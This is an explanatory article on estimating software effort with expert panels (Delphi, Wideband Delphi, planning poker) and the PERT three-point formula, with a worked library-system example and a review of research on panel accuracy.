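# Estimating software cost with an expert panel and a three-point weighted formula

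## What is estimated, and where the panel and the formula come from

Software cost estimation means forecasting how much work, and so how much money, a piece of software will take before anyone has built it. A common method relies on a panel: several experienced people each give a figure, compare their answers and revise them over a few rounds. Many teams add a formula that reduces a low, a middle and a high value to one number:

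(low + 4 × middle + high) / 6

Researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, devised the panel procedure to get forecasts from experts. A US Navy team separately devised the formula to predict when the parts of a missile would be ready. Software engineers later combined the two.

Managers turn to such methods because they must make a decision and have little other information. Records of past projects seldom help much. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, surveyed ten software organisations and found that most could draw on no more than ten earlier projects, with 20% to 30% of the data missing. One organisation had collected data on about 600 projects, but the data were so inconsistent and incomplete that they were practically useless for estimation.

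Formal models instead calculate effort from measurable quantities, mainly the number of lines of code, but at the start of a project that number is itself a guess. Hari, Prasad Reddy and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying the Importance of Software Reuse in COCOMO81, COCOMOII*, ran one of the best-known models, COCOMO, on 30 finished projects. With the basic model's standard constants for simple projects, its errors ranged from −98% to +208% of the recorded effort. Some of this error probably comes from the records, since one entry lists 775 person-months of effort for a program of 6,200 lines. Still, such results would give a manager good reason to ask people who had built something similar.

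### Estimates, plans, budgets and bids

Effort is the working time a piece of software takes, in person-hours or person-days. It makes up the main part of the cost, which is the effort multiplied by the cost of an hour of work, plus equipment and licences. Schedule concerns calendar dates. Forty person-days of work take one developer eight weeks. Two developers may finish in four weeks if the work divides cleanly, but the effort is still forty person-days.

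A most likely estimate is the single value that the estimator thinks most probable. It is a forecast, whereas a plan, a budget and a bid are decisions. *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (U.S. Navy Special Projects Office, 1958), which introduced the formula, defines a plan as an ordered sequence of events needed to reach an objective, and a schedule as that plan with calendar dates attached. A budget is the amount an organisation is willing to spend, and a bid is the price a supplier offers a customer. A manager who estimates 100 person-days may plan for 120 to leave a margin and bid as if the job took 90 because a competitor is cheap, but neither decision is a reason to change the estimate.

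In practice, organisations confuse estimates with bids and budgets. Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1983 survey of the field, listed seven ways organisations arrived at a cost figure and rejected two of them outright. In "price-to-win", the estimate is whatever price should secure the contract, so a bid replaces the forecast. In the "Parkinson" method, named after the saying that work expands to fill the available volume, the estimate equals the resources on hand, so a budget replaces the forecast. This still happens. Lee and Senapathi, in *Agile Effort Estimation Usage in the Sri Lankan Software Industry*, surveyed 93 practitioners in March 2024, and ten of them named deliberate underestimation, to win work or keep a client, as a cause of inaccurate estimates.

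The Navy team had the same problem in the 1950s. It warned its interviewers not to accept times from plans and contracts uncritically, because people had set them in haste and under other pressures, without indicating how uncertain they were.

Estimates can legitimately inform the other figures. Trendowicz and colleagues distinguish projects with a fixed price, where the manager uses the estimate to work out how much functionality the money will buy, from projects with a fixed product, where the manager uses it to work out what the functionality will cost. Both uses require the estimator to make the forecast without considering the answer the business would like.

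Even an honest estimate is uncertain early in a project because, as Boehm pointed out, an incomplete specification describes a range of possible products, each with its own cost. He put the possible error at a factor of four in either direction when a team first weighs up alternative concepts, two once it has settled how the system will operate, and 1.5 once it has written the requirements. If the first estimate is 100 person-days, the actual effort could be anywhere from 25 to 400.

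### Delphi at RAND, and its software variant

The panel procedure derives from Delphi, a method in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the answers, and revise their own over several rounds. RAND dates Delphi to the late 1940s, and the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's dates it to 1948. Its inventors distrusted committees, so they replaced meetings with a series of questionnaires. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), an account from inside RAND, lists three problems with meetings of experts. Dominant personalities prevailed, people wanted the group's approval, and nobody liked to abandon an opinion they had voiced publicly. After each round of questionnaires, the organisers sent back the median and the middle half of the answers, and later also the reasons behind the high and low ones. The median of the last round became the group's answer.

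The earliest experiment that Brown describes took place around 1952, though RAND did not release the results until 1962. Seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the last. The experiment is evidence that Delphi brings experts' answers closer together, but it could not test whether the answers became more accurate, because nobody could compare them with a true value.

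In 1970, John Farquhar wrote a RAND memorandum titled *A preliminary inquiry into the software estimation process*. *Delphi and group estimation* (2021), a post on the blog Shape of Code, identifies this as the first application of Delphi to software estimation, although the post's author had no copy of the memorandum to hand. Farquhar and Barry Boehm, who also worked at RAND, then changed the method. In their version, Wideband Delphi, the experts still write down their estimates anonymously, but they also meet to discuss the work between rounds. The name refers to this broader communication. *Convergence of Expert Opinion via the Wideband Delphi Method* (Valerdi, 2011) reports that Boehm found discussion made the results more accurate, whereas the original Delphi assumed it would make them less accurate.

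Boehm's 1981 book, also titled *Software Engineering Economics*, brought Wideband Delphi to many readers. By 1990 the method was standard advice. Saker (1990), in a paper on estimating development projects, listed it first among the techniques. Many programmers today know a shorter descendant, planning poker, in which team members reveal their estimates at the same time, discuss the highest and lowest, and estimate again.

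### Three times for each part of a missile

The formula has its origin in the Polaris programme, the US Navy's effort to build a ballistic missile that submarines could launch. The programme involved perhaps 5,000 separate events that managers needed to follow, much of the work had no precedent, and its Special Projects Office wanted early warning of delays. On 27 January 1958, by the Navy's own report, a team from that office, the consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the contractor Lockheed began work on a remedy. They called it PERT, at first for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. (A later history, Mosaic Projects' *Understanding PERT*, puts the start a year earlier.)

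Engineers on the programme told the team that the only realistic way to predict research work was to give a range of times. PERT therefore asked for three times for each activity: an optimistic one (*a*), a most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*). From these the team calculated an expected time,

expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

along with a measure of its uncertainty. They then added up the expected times along the chains of activities that led to each event, which gave a forecast date and the probability of meeting the official one. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, presented the method to a wider public the following year.

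Publicity helped make PERT popular. Mosaic Projects, an Australian project-management firm, reports that the Polaris programme made little use of the technique, but that the head of the programme used it very successfully to manage outsiders' impressions. PERT/Cost, which extended the technique to money, followed in 1962, according to Mosaic Projects' *The Origins of CPM, PDM and PERT Schedules*. By 1964 there were more than 1,000 books and articles on PERT.

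Two features of PERT matter for its later use in software. It estimated elapsed time, the weeks between the start and the end of an activity, whereas software estimators now apply the same arithmetic to effort. Its three times also came from one person, preferably the engineer who would do the work or directly supervise it. The Navy team expected that it would rarely find more than one authoritative source for an activity. To check for personal bias, it suggested also asking an outsider where possible, for instance a Lockheed technician who knew the work of the engine maker Aerojet. The low and high values still expressed what a single engineer thought might happen.

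### One formula, two readings

Software planners began using PERT in the 1960s and eventually combined its formula with the expert panel. One method keeps the Navy's definitions of the three values. Several engineers each give a low, a most likely and a high figure, and the team averages each type of figure separately and applies the formula to the three averages.

Other descriptions are looser. Hari and colleagues give a short account of what they call the "Delphi model", which they also call the expert judgment model. The experts meet and consider the project's requirements, someone collects an estimate from each of them and distributes the figures to all for discussion, and the cost then follows from

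(least estimation + 4 × average estimation + highest estimation) / 6.

The formula uses PERT's weights but replaces PERT's "most likely" value with the "average". Hari and colleagues give no derivation for this change. They also do not say whether each expert supplies three values or only one. The wording fits a single value better, in which case the organiser takes the smallest, the mean and the largest of the panel's figures.

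The same three numbers can come from one person's range or from the spread of a panel's estimates. Suppose one developer thinks a task will most likely take 10 days, but could take as few as 6 or as many as 20. The formula gives (6 + 4 × 10 + 20) / 6 = 11 days. Now suppose five developers each give one figure for the task: 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20 days. The lowest, average and highest are again 6, 10 and 20, so the result is still 11. But the 20 is now one developer's most likely estimate rather than a bad outcome that someone can imagine. That developer may have spotted a difficulty that the other four missed, or may have misunderstood the task. If the project file records only "6, 10, 20", a reader can't tell where the numbers came from. Whether the 11 deserves equal trust in both cases depends on the formula's assumptions about its inputs.

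### How common expert estimation is

Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, defines expert estimation as estimation by a recognised expert on the task, where a significant part of the reasoning is intuitive and so can't be fully reconstructed. The definition covers everything from a gut feeling to a panel with checklists and past data. Jørgensen found no survey in which most estimates came from formal models.

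| Survey | What it counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch organisations, 1991 | Organisations that made estimates | 62% intuition and experience, 16% formal models | Jørgensen |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 1991 | Estimators, by main technique | 83% informal analogy, 7% models | Jørgensen |
| New Zealand organisations, 1996 | Organisations, several answers allowed | 86% expert estimation, 26% models | Jørgensen |
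| A telecom company, 1997 | Project estimates | 84% expert judgement | Jørgensen |
| A software company, 2002 | Project estimates | 72% expert judgement | Jørgensen |
| Agile practitioners in 16 countries, 2015 | 60 people, several answers allowed | 63% planning poker, 47% analogy, 38% expert judgement | Lee and Senapathi |
| Agile practitioners in Sri Lanka, 2024 | 93 people, one answer each | 50.5% planning poker, 30.1% expert estimation, 5.4% three-point estimation | Lee and Senapathi |

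The percentages count different things and do not form a trend, but they all suggest that human judgement is widely used in estimation. Trendowicz and colleagues found it in nine of the ten organisations they studied. Purely ad hoc estimates were rare, and a group of experts typically met and followed some structured process. Organisations spent an average of 6% of a project's budget on estimation, which the researchers thought was too little for methods that need several experts.

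More recent work describes the same practices under newer names. *A Systematic Literature Review on Reasons and Approaches for Accurate Effort Estimations* (Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karuasekera, 2024) states that agile teams, which plan their work in short cycles, generally rely on consensus methods such as planning poker. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) still lists planning poker and expert judgement among the most popular techniques.

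The Sri Lankan figures are the newest in the table, but they describe a narrow part of the industry, because Lee and Senapathi recruited through a LinkedIn post and four in five respondents used Scrum, the most common agile method. Most respondents (61.3%) estimated in story points, a unit in which a team rates the relative size of a piece of work, rather than in hours or days. Only five respondents chose three-point estimation, and four of them worked in hours. Each respondent could name only one technique, so a team that ran a panel and then applied the formula had to pick one, and the survey cannot show how many teams combine the two.

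## Running the panel, round by round

Boehm's 1981 book laid out Wideband Delphi in six steps:

1. A coordinator gives each expert a specification and an estimation form.
2. The coordinator calls a meeting, where the experts discuss estimation issues with the coordinator and one another.
3. The experts fill in their forms anonymously.
4. The coordinator circulates a summary of the estimates.
5. The coordinator calls another meeting, where the experts discuss the points on which their estimates differ widely.
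6. The experts fill in the forms again, still anonymously, and the group repeats steps 4 to 6 as often as it needs to.

These steps leave the coordinator many decisions, including whom to invite, what to put in the summary and when to stop. In the 1990s Mary Sakry and Neil Potter, of the Dallas consulting firm The Process Group, added the missing detail in a procedure built around two meetings. The panel agrees on what it is estimating at a kickoff meeting. The members then prepare figures alone, and compare and revise them at an estimation meeting. The consultant Karl Wiegers described this procedure for programmers in Dr. Dobb's, and Stellman and Greene's *Estimation* (2005), a textbook chapter, turned it into a script. The two accounts follow the same outline but differ on some practical points.

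### Choosing the panel

Stellman and Greene recommend three to seven estimators, with someone from every engineering group that will work on the product. Wiegers asks for the project manager and two to four others. Plain Delphi can take more people because they never have to meet, and *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, suggests 5 to 20. In a two-hour meeting, though, every member has to go through a task list and answer questions. A fourth or fifth member mostly adds another kind of knowledge, since a tester and a database specialist will each think of work that a programmer overlooks.

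*Planning Poker*, a guide from the training company Mountain Goat Software, recommends that the people who will do the work estimate it, because they know the tasks best. Wiegers adds that people feel more committed to estimates they helped produce. On agile teams, nobody knows in advance who will do which piece of work, so Cohn, in *Agile Estimating and Planning*, has the whole team estimate together.

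The argument for including outsiders is that people judge their own work too kindly. In *Planning Poker*, a 2006 conference talk, Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold observe that people are more willing to point out optimism in someone else's estimate than in their own. Saker wanted every formal re-estimate to include people from outside the project. He also suggested that large departments keep a pool of estimators, of about project-manager grade, whose main job remained building systems, because he had found that people who only estimated became less accurate after about six months. A sensible compromise is to take most of the panel from the team and add one or two outsiders who have built something similar.

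The moderator runs the meetings, collects the figures and makes sure that everyone contributes. Stellman and Greene want someone with no stake in the result. This normally rules out the project manager, whose knowledge of the priorities is more useful on the panel. They allow the moderator to estimate but prefer that he or she does not. Wiegers looks for a moderator who knows enough to estimate but stays impartial. A moderator who estimates has a reason to steer the discussion towards their own figure, so it is safer for the moderator not to estimate.

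Managers, users and other interested parties can attend as observers. Stellman and Greene encourage this because distrust spoils estimates. Some managers routinely cut programmers' figures by a third or a half, and programmers respond by padding them. A manager who has heard the panel discuss the work has less reason to suspect padding. But estimators may shade their figures to suit the audience, and people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already heard, so observers should keep any budget or deadline to themselves until the last round.

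### Before anyone estimates

The person who wants the estimate writes a description of the software, and the moderator sends it out before the kickoff meeting. Stellman and Greene add a goal statement of a few sentences at most, such as "programming and testing for the first phase". Without one, some panel members may include user manuals or support in their figures while others leave them out. If the panel decides it doesn't know enough to estimate, the session ends, and the project manager has to supply the missing information before starting another.

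The kickoff meeting also brings out assumptions. When two people's estimates differ widely, they have often imagined different products. Stellman and Greene give the example of a small program that sets a computer's clock. One developer assumes that users will type a command, while another assumes a full graphical interface tied into the operating system's control panel. The panel doesn't have to find out which of them is right. It chooses one version, writes it down as an assumption and estimates on that basis. If the assumption later proves wrong, the project manager can show why the estimate has changed. The moderator can prompt the panel with a few questions:

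- How will this project differ from earlier ones?
- Which standards will be expensive to meet?
- What decisions about technology has someone already taken?
- What does the team already disagree about?

The panel then agrees on a unit, normally person-hours or person-days. It keeps a separate list for waiting time, such as the days before a new server is ready, and for holidays, status meetings and other overheads.

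The two accounts differ most on the work breakdown structure. Stellman and Greene have the panel draw up 10 to 20 tasks together at the kickoff meeting, so that everyone estimates the same items and the moderator can compare the figures task by task. Wiegers has each member write a list alone and is uncomfortable estimating any task above about 20 hours. Merging separate lists takes extra time, but five people working apart are less likely to all overlook the same task. Stellman and Greene get some of this benefit by asking members to add missing tasks while they prepare their figures.

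Wiegers allows up to an hour for the kickoff meeting. Stellman and Greene schedule at least two hours because their panel also has to agree on a task list.

### Round one

Each member estimates every task without consulting the others. To keep the figures comparable, Wiegers tells estimators to assume that one person does all the tasks, one after another and without interruption. He concedes that uninterrupted work may seem absurdly optimistic, but the assumption keeps scheduling problems out of the effort estimate. Estimators also need to include the work of fixing faults found in testing. In Wiegers's first session, every participant forgot quality control in the first round.

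At the start of the estimation meeting, the moderator collects each member's total and marks it as a cross on a line, without names. Suppose a town library wants to replace its book-lending system. The panel has two developers, a tester, the project manager and a database specialist, and someone from another team moderates. They have agreed to estimate in person-hours and to accept a range whose highest total is at most twice the lowest. Each member has listed the tasks alone, as Wiegers recommends. The five totals are 300, 420, 450, 600 and 1,100 hours.

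Leaving out the names guards against the dominant personalities that worried Delphi's inventors. Wiegers adds that it makes members less likely to defer to the most respected person when their own analysis leads to a different conclusion. In 2003, however, the software company Rational issued an edited version of Wiegers's text that made anonymity optional.

The moderator also chooses how much of the range to show the panel. In the procedure Saker describes, the coordinator tells each expert only the median, which here is 450 hours. Four of the estimators would learn that they were within 150 hours of it. The database specialist would learn only that 1,100 hours was far above it, and might feel pressure to lower the estimate. If the moderator charts all five figures instead, everyone can see the gap that needs explaining.

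### Discussion and round two

The panel next discusses the tasks and assumptions without mentioning hours. Members can therefore disagree only about the work itself, and they can often settle those disagreements by adding an assumption. Stellman and Greene expect the first discussion to take about 40 minutes and later ones about 20. From the second round on, the moderator directs attention to the tasks with the widest spread of estimates.

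In the library session, each estimator reads out a task list. The database specialist's list includes moving 20 years of records from the old system into the new one, at 480 hours. The other four forgot this data migration. Without it, the specialist's total would be 620 hours, so the five estimates for the rest of the work run from 300 to 620, and most of the apparent disagreement came from the missing task. The 300-hour estimate is low because that developer allowed nothing for testing and rework.

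Panelists weaken the anonymity when they read their own lists aloud. Once the specialist has described a large task that nobody else counted, everyone can guess who gave the estimate of 1,100. To prevent this, the moderator can collect the lists and read them out.

The panel then discusses how many records need to move. The specialist assumed the library would keep every loan ever recorded and the project team would remove the duplicate entries. The others think current members and open loans will be enough, and that library staff can clean up the data. Nobody at the meeting can speak for the library, so the panel writes down the smaller scope as an assumption. Everyone then revises their figures in silence. On The Process Group's form, estimators write only the changes, such as +4 or −3, next to their original figures.

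| Hours | A, developer | B, developer | C, tester | D, project manager | E, database specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 300 | 420 | 450 | 600 | 1,100 | 574 |
| Change | +280 | +240 | +250 | +220 | −160 | +166 |
| Round two | 580 | 660 | 700 | 820 | 940 | 740 |

The moderator charts the round-two totals on a new line below the old one, again without names. The highest estimate is now 1.6 times the lowest, down from 3.7 times in round one, and the average has risen. Wiegers notes that a second round may produce a narrower range around a higher average, which makes sense if panels forget tasks more often than they count them twice. Every change has a stated reason. The specialist lowered the estimate because the migration got smaller, and the other four raised theirs because they had left the migration out.

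### When to stop

Wiegers ends the session when any one of four things happens:

- the panel has completed four rounds;
- the range has narrowed to a width that the panel set in advance;
- the time for the meeting, usually two hours, has run out;
- nobody is willing to change their latest figure.

The library panel can stop after round two because 940 is less than twice 580. Setting the maximum width beforehand helps, since almost any range can look acceptable at the end of a long meeting. The estimates don't have to match. OTexts describes consensus as satisfactory once the variation has fallen far enough. It reports that two or three rounds of plain Delphi are usually enough and that experts tend to drop out if there are many more.

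More rounds don't always bring more agreement. Valerdi had 40 volunteers, mostly from aerospace and defence companies, rate 14 cost drivers over three rounds of Wideband Delphi. Cost drivers are the factors that a cost model uses to adjust its estimate, such as the experience of the staff or the quality of their tools. The volunteers had worked in software systems engineering for 18 years on average. Valerdi measured their agreement by the relative spread of the ratings, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. (In the library example it falls from 0.55 to 0.19.)

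By the third round, the relative spread had fallen for eight of the drivers, barely changed for three and risen for three. For staff experience it fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but for tool support it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. No driver's spread changed by more than 0.03 between the first and second rounds, so a coordinator who stopped after the second would have concluded that discussion made almost no difference.

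Valerdi concluded that the results partly supported his hypothesis that experts converge after three rounds. But the volunteers saw a default value for each driver at the start of every round, and they may have agreed partly because that value influenced them. They were also rating the influence of general factors, and Valerdi cautions that the results may not carry over to forecasts of future events, which include project estimates.

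Estimates can also converge on the wrong figure. If the database specialist had missed the library session, the other four estimates, which ranged from 300 to 600 hours, would have met the panel's stopping rule in round one. The panel would have accepted an average of about 443 hours. All four estimators would have overlooked data migration, and the chart would not have shown the omission.

Panelists may also agree only to match their peers, and Valerdi warns that the resulting estimate then has little practical use. Boehm, Abts and Chulani (2000), in *Software development cost estimation approaches*, point out that an expert's opinion usually cannot be tested until it is too late to repair the damage. Experiments that have compared panels' estimates with actual results are a better guide to accuracy than how closely a panel agrees.

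If the range is still wide when the panel runs out of time, the moderator should record it unchanged so the project manager knows that the panel lacks information or that its members still understand the work differently.

### The final record

After the meeting, the project manager or the moderator merges the task lists and the estimates. Tasks with the same name may differ in content. Wiegers gives the example of two people who each list "implement a class", where one includes testing and code review and the other only means writing the code. He also warns the project manager against replacing the panel's figures with preferred ones at this stage. For the library project, the merged estimates in hours look like this:

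| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and search | 90 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 130 | 106 |
| Loans and returns | 130 | 140 | 140 | 190 | 200 | 160 |
| Member accounts | 80 | 80 | 90 | 120 | 120 | 98 |
| Testing and rework | 80 | 110 | 120 | 170 | 170 | 130 |
| Data migration | 200 | 240 | 250 | 220 | 320 | 246 |
| Total | 580 | 660 | 700 | 820 | 940 | 740 |

The record also needs some text:

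- **Scope and unit:** the first release of the lending system, in person-hours, without holidays or status meetings.
- **Assumptions:** only current members and open loans move to the new system, and library staff remove duplicate records.
- **Rounds:** two, with totals of 300 to 1,100 hours in the first and 580 to 940 in the second. The panel stopped because the range was within the agreed limit.
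- **Open question:** the highest estimate for testing and rework is more than twice the lowest, so the panel should discuss what the task includes.

Stellman and Greene often drop the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, to remove outliers. On the library panel's final totals, this only lowers the average from 740 hours to 727. On the round-one totals, it would have given 490 hours and thrown out the only estimate that included the migration. Wiegers's safer advice is to find out why an estimate is so different before considering whether to change or discard it.

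Sometimes one member still disagrees at the end. Stellman and Greene suggest another meeting to hear that person out, particularly if he or she will be doing the task. The project manager makes the final decision, but the record should include the dissenting estimate and the reason for it.

The person who asked for the estimate will probably want a single number. Project Times' *Stop Promising Miracles*, a later version of Wiegers's text, describes ways to report the result of a panel whose five estimates average 1,974 hours and range from 1,650 to 2,250. The project manager can report the average alone, which Wiegers thinks is likely to be too low, give it with a margin (+276, −324), or present 1,974 as the planned case, 1,650 as the best case and 2,250 as the worst case. The last set of labels is too strong, because 1,650 is one person's estimate, and that person may not have been imagining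 a project in which everything went well. For the library, "740 hours, from five estimates between 580 and 940" is more accurate.

Wiegers closes with a 30- to 60-minute review meeting in which the panel checks the merged list for missing tasks. His meetings take up to about four hours in total. For five estimators and a moderator, that is up to about 24 person-hours, or about 3% of the library project, not counting private preparation. Plain Delphi takes less meeting time but longer overall, as it did with RAND's weekly questionnaires.

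The panel should estimate again as the project becomes clearer. Saker called for at least two new estimates, one after the feasibility study and one after the requirements specification. Later rounds go faster if the same people return, according to the Rational edition, but the new estimate may fall outside the old range. If it is higher, the project manager has a risk to deal with at once. In the column *{End Bracket}*, Microsoft engineer Waletzky describes a team that used Wideband Delphi routinely, whenever it added requirements to its list and again when it planned each 30-day cycle.

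### Planning poker

Planning poker shortens the procedure to a few minutes per piece of work. Agile Alliance, which promotes agile methods, traces the technique's current form to a 2002 article by James Grenning and its popularity to Cohn's book.

Each estimator holds a set of cards with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. The gaps widen because people can't estimate large items as precisely as small ones. A moderator reads out a user story, a short description of something a user wants to do. The estimators ask questions, and each privately picks a card. They turn their cards over together, and the estimators with the highest and lowest cards explain their choices. After a few minutes' discussion, everyone picks again. Cohn finds that reaching agreement rarely takes more than three rounds. The explanations often reveal different ideas of the work, as they did in the library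 session. In Cohn's example, one player plans to use a database and has allowed a day for building a mock version to test against, while another would simply store the information in a file.

Everyone whose work is needed for the story can play, including testers and designers. Cohn splits groups of more than ten into smaller teams of at least three estimators. The teams first estimate 10 to 20 stories together so that a "5" means the same to each team. The product owner, who decides what the product should do, attends but doesn't normally play a card. The programmer Ron Jeffries, quoted in InfoQ's *How Should a Product Owner Participate in a Planning Poker Session?* (2010), said product owners should be there to explain what they meant, and should estimate only if they plan to write the code. A ScrumMaster, who looks after the team's working process, plays only if the team asks, according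 to Mountain Goat Software's *3 roles that need to be involved in agile estimating*.

Cohn keeps the discussion short by putting a two-minute sand timer on the table. Anyone can turn it over, and the team estimates again when the sand runs out. Estimating a first batch of stories takes two or three meetings of one to three hours each.

The players don't all have to finish on the same card. If the cards are 5, 5, 5 and 3, Cohn asks the low estimator whether 5 is acceptable. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold recommend holding another round when the differences are large and using an average or the majority's figure when they are small. Requiring every card to match gives players a reason to guess what the most stubborn senior member will play and play it too.

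| Method | Who knows whose estimate | Discussion | Written reasons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Delphi | Only the organisers | None | Organisers summarise them for the panel | Often weeks |
| Boehm's Wideband Delphi | Nobody on the panel | Before round one and between rounds | Optional | At least two meetings |
| Sakry and Potter's version | Nobody on the panel, at least in the early rounds | As in Boehm's, but without mentioning hours | Task lists and assumptions | About four hours of meetings, plus preparation |
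| Planning poker | Everyone, once the cards are face up | Before and between rounds | Only the moderator's notes | A few minutes per story |

Planning poker therefore keeps the independent first estimate but gives up anonymity once the players turn their cards over. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold list peer pressure and anchoring among its hazards. They also warn that discussion can inflate a task, because each person may add another concern. The lack of written assumptions matters less for a story the team will start next week than for a contract a customer will sign. The cards alone also don't give a project cost. Many teams estimate in story points, which someone then has to convert into hours.

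### Signs of a failing session

A moderator can often tell during the session that the figures are becoming less trustworthy:

- **Estimates move towards the senior person's figure, but nobody has mentioned a new task or assumption.** The moderator can ask everyone to write a reason beside each change, and can discard the round if the reasons are missing.
- **The first-round estimates almost match.** The members may have compared notes beforehand, or they may all have heard the same budget. Asking to see the task lists will show whether they did the work separately.
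- **Only the highest estimator has to give reasons.** In the library session the lowest estimate was missing two tasks. Cohn has both the highest and the lowest estimators explain themselves, and takes care that it doesn't come across as an attack.
- **Somebody mentions a target.** Once an observer has said that the customer expects 500 hours, the panel can't forget it. The moderator should at least note when it happened and compare the estimates before and after.
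- **One specialist has said nothing.** That person may be the only one who knows about a missing task, so the moderator should ask directly what the list leaves out.
- **The panel has started designing the software.** It should write down an assumption and return to estimating.

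## Choosing between discussion, anonymous rounds and a plain average

A manager can get a group estimate without meetings by asking several people for a figure and averaging their answers. The library panel's meetings, by comparison, took up to about 24 person-hours. Discussion and repeated rounds are worth that time only if they produce a better figure than the average of the first round.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

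Shape of Code analyses a project with 47 developers and 13,669 tasks, in which some developers consistently estimated too high and others consistently too low. If a panel contains both kinds of people, averaging their estimates partly cancels these errors. Averaging doesn't correct an error that every member makes, such as overlooking the same task, which makes all the estimates too low.

A formula shows how much the shared part matters. Suppose *n* people estimate a task, and each person's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and so a variance of σ². Suppose also that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. This is 0 if one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always err together. The sum of the *n* estimates has a variance of *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* gives the average, and divides the variance by *n*²:

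variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

As the panel grows, the variance falls towards *r*σ² but never below it. If each person's errors have a standard deviation of 100 hours, the average has these standard deviations:

| Estimators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 81 | 89 |
| 3 | 58 | 73 | 86 |
| 5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |
| 10 | 32 | 61 | 80 |
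| No limit | 0 | 55 | 77 |

Three estimators whose errors correlate at 0.3 produce a more accurate average than ten whose errors correlate at 0.6, which is the statistical reason for choosing panel members from different roles.

The formula covers only the scatter of the errors, not any constant tendency to estimate too low, which averaging doesn't reduce. The typical size of an error, measured as the root mean squared error, is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. If estimates are 150 hours too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100 hours, one estimator's typical error is √(150² + 100²), or 180 hours. Averaging the estimates of five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 164 hours.

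Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the error of the mean can't exceed the average error of the individual estimates, and that the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. A manager who can't tell which expert is best will therefore do at least as well, on average, by taking the mean as by picking one expert at random.

### RAND's experiments with students

Norman Dalkey's experiments at RAND in 1968 tested whether further rounds add anything to this. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts they didn't know but could reason about, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students answered in Delphi rounds, and their first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

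Dalkey first tested plain pooling by drawing random groups of various sizes from the recorded answers and comparing each group's median with the truth. The error shrank as the groups grew, and was still shrinking at 29 people, the largest size he tried. But the medians were further from the truth than random scatter could explain, so the students also had errors in common.

The second round helped a little. Of 220 group medians, 89 moved closer to the truth, 51 moved away and 80 stayed the same. Dalkey attributed part of the improvement to the students who kept their first answers, because they tended to be more accurate than those who changed. For example, suppose the true value is 100. Three people answer 100 and don't change it, while three others answer 40 and then move up to 60 after seeing the group's result. The group's mean rises from 70 to 80, although nobody has learned anything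 about the subject.

The students moved their answers toward the group's median much more than toward the truth, so the answers converged faster than they improved. In one four-round experiment, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. Dalkey also had some students explain their unusual answers and gave the group a summary of their reasons, but this did not make the answers more accurate.

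He then compared anonymous rounds with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, half by each method. The anonymous answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussed answer on seven, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. In another experiment, 23 students completed an anonymous second round and then talked in groups of two or three. The anonymous round improved eight of the 20 medians and worsened four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

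Someone can look up the answer to an almanac question, but nobody knows a project's cost until the project ends. Dalkey and Brown therefore repeated the test with forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). They divided 151 students into eight groups and asked them to forecast economic, political and population figures up to about six months ahead. Each group answered 20 of the 40 questions, and the researchers could later score 32 of the 40.

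After one round of feedback, 45 group medians were more accurate, 14 were less accurate and 69 had not changed. The improvements were small. For the groups that gave single figures, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before the feedback and 2.6 after it. The spread of the answers shrank much more, so on 29 of the 32 questions the error grew relative to the spread, typically by a factor of 1.8. A manager who judged the forecasts by how closely the students agreed would have become too confident in them.

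### Sackman's criticism

Barry Boehm, who had helped turn Delphi into Wideband Delphi, also prompted RAND to examine the original method critically. In the resulting report, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

Sackman's main objection was that only the first round collects independent opinions, because the median that members see afterwards acts as the "correct" answer. He compared the process with a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when there is nothing to compare it with, and estimated how far it had moved. Once they heard one another's answers, their own converged within about three rounds, although the light had never moved. Sackman added that members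 also feel pressure to agree in late rounds, because continued disagreement could mean another tedious questionnaire for everyone.

He also thought the comparisons with discussion were unfair. Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random. Delphi's supporters often cited a 1966 dissertation by Robert Campbell, in which the Delphi groups made the better forecast for 13 of 16 economic indicators and the other groups for two. But the other groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator.

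Sackman also reported on John Farquhar's 1970 experiment, which brought Delphi to software estimation. The groups that met face to face consistently did substantially better on a complex software estimate than the anonymous ones. So the earliest software evidence went against anonymous rounds, which the almanac experiments had slightly favoured.

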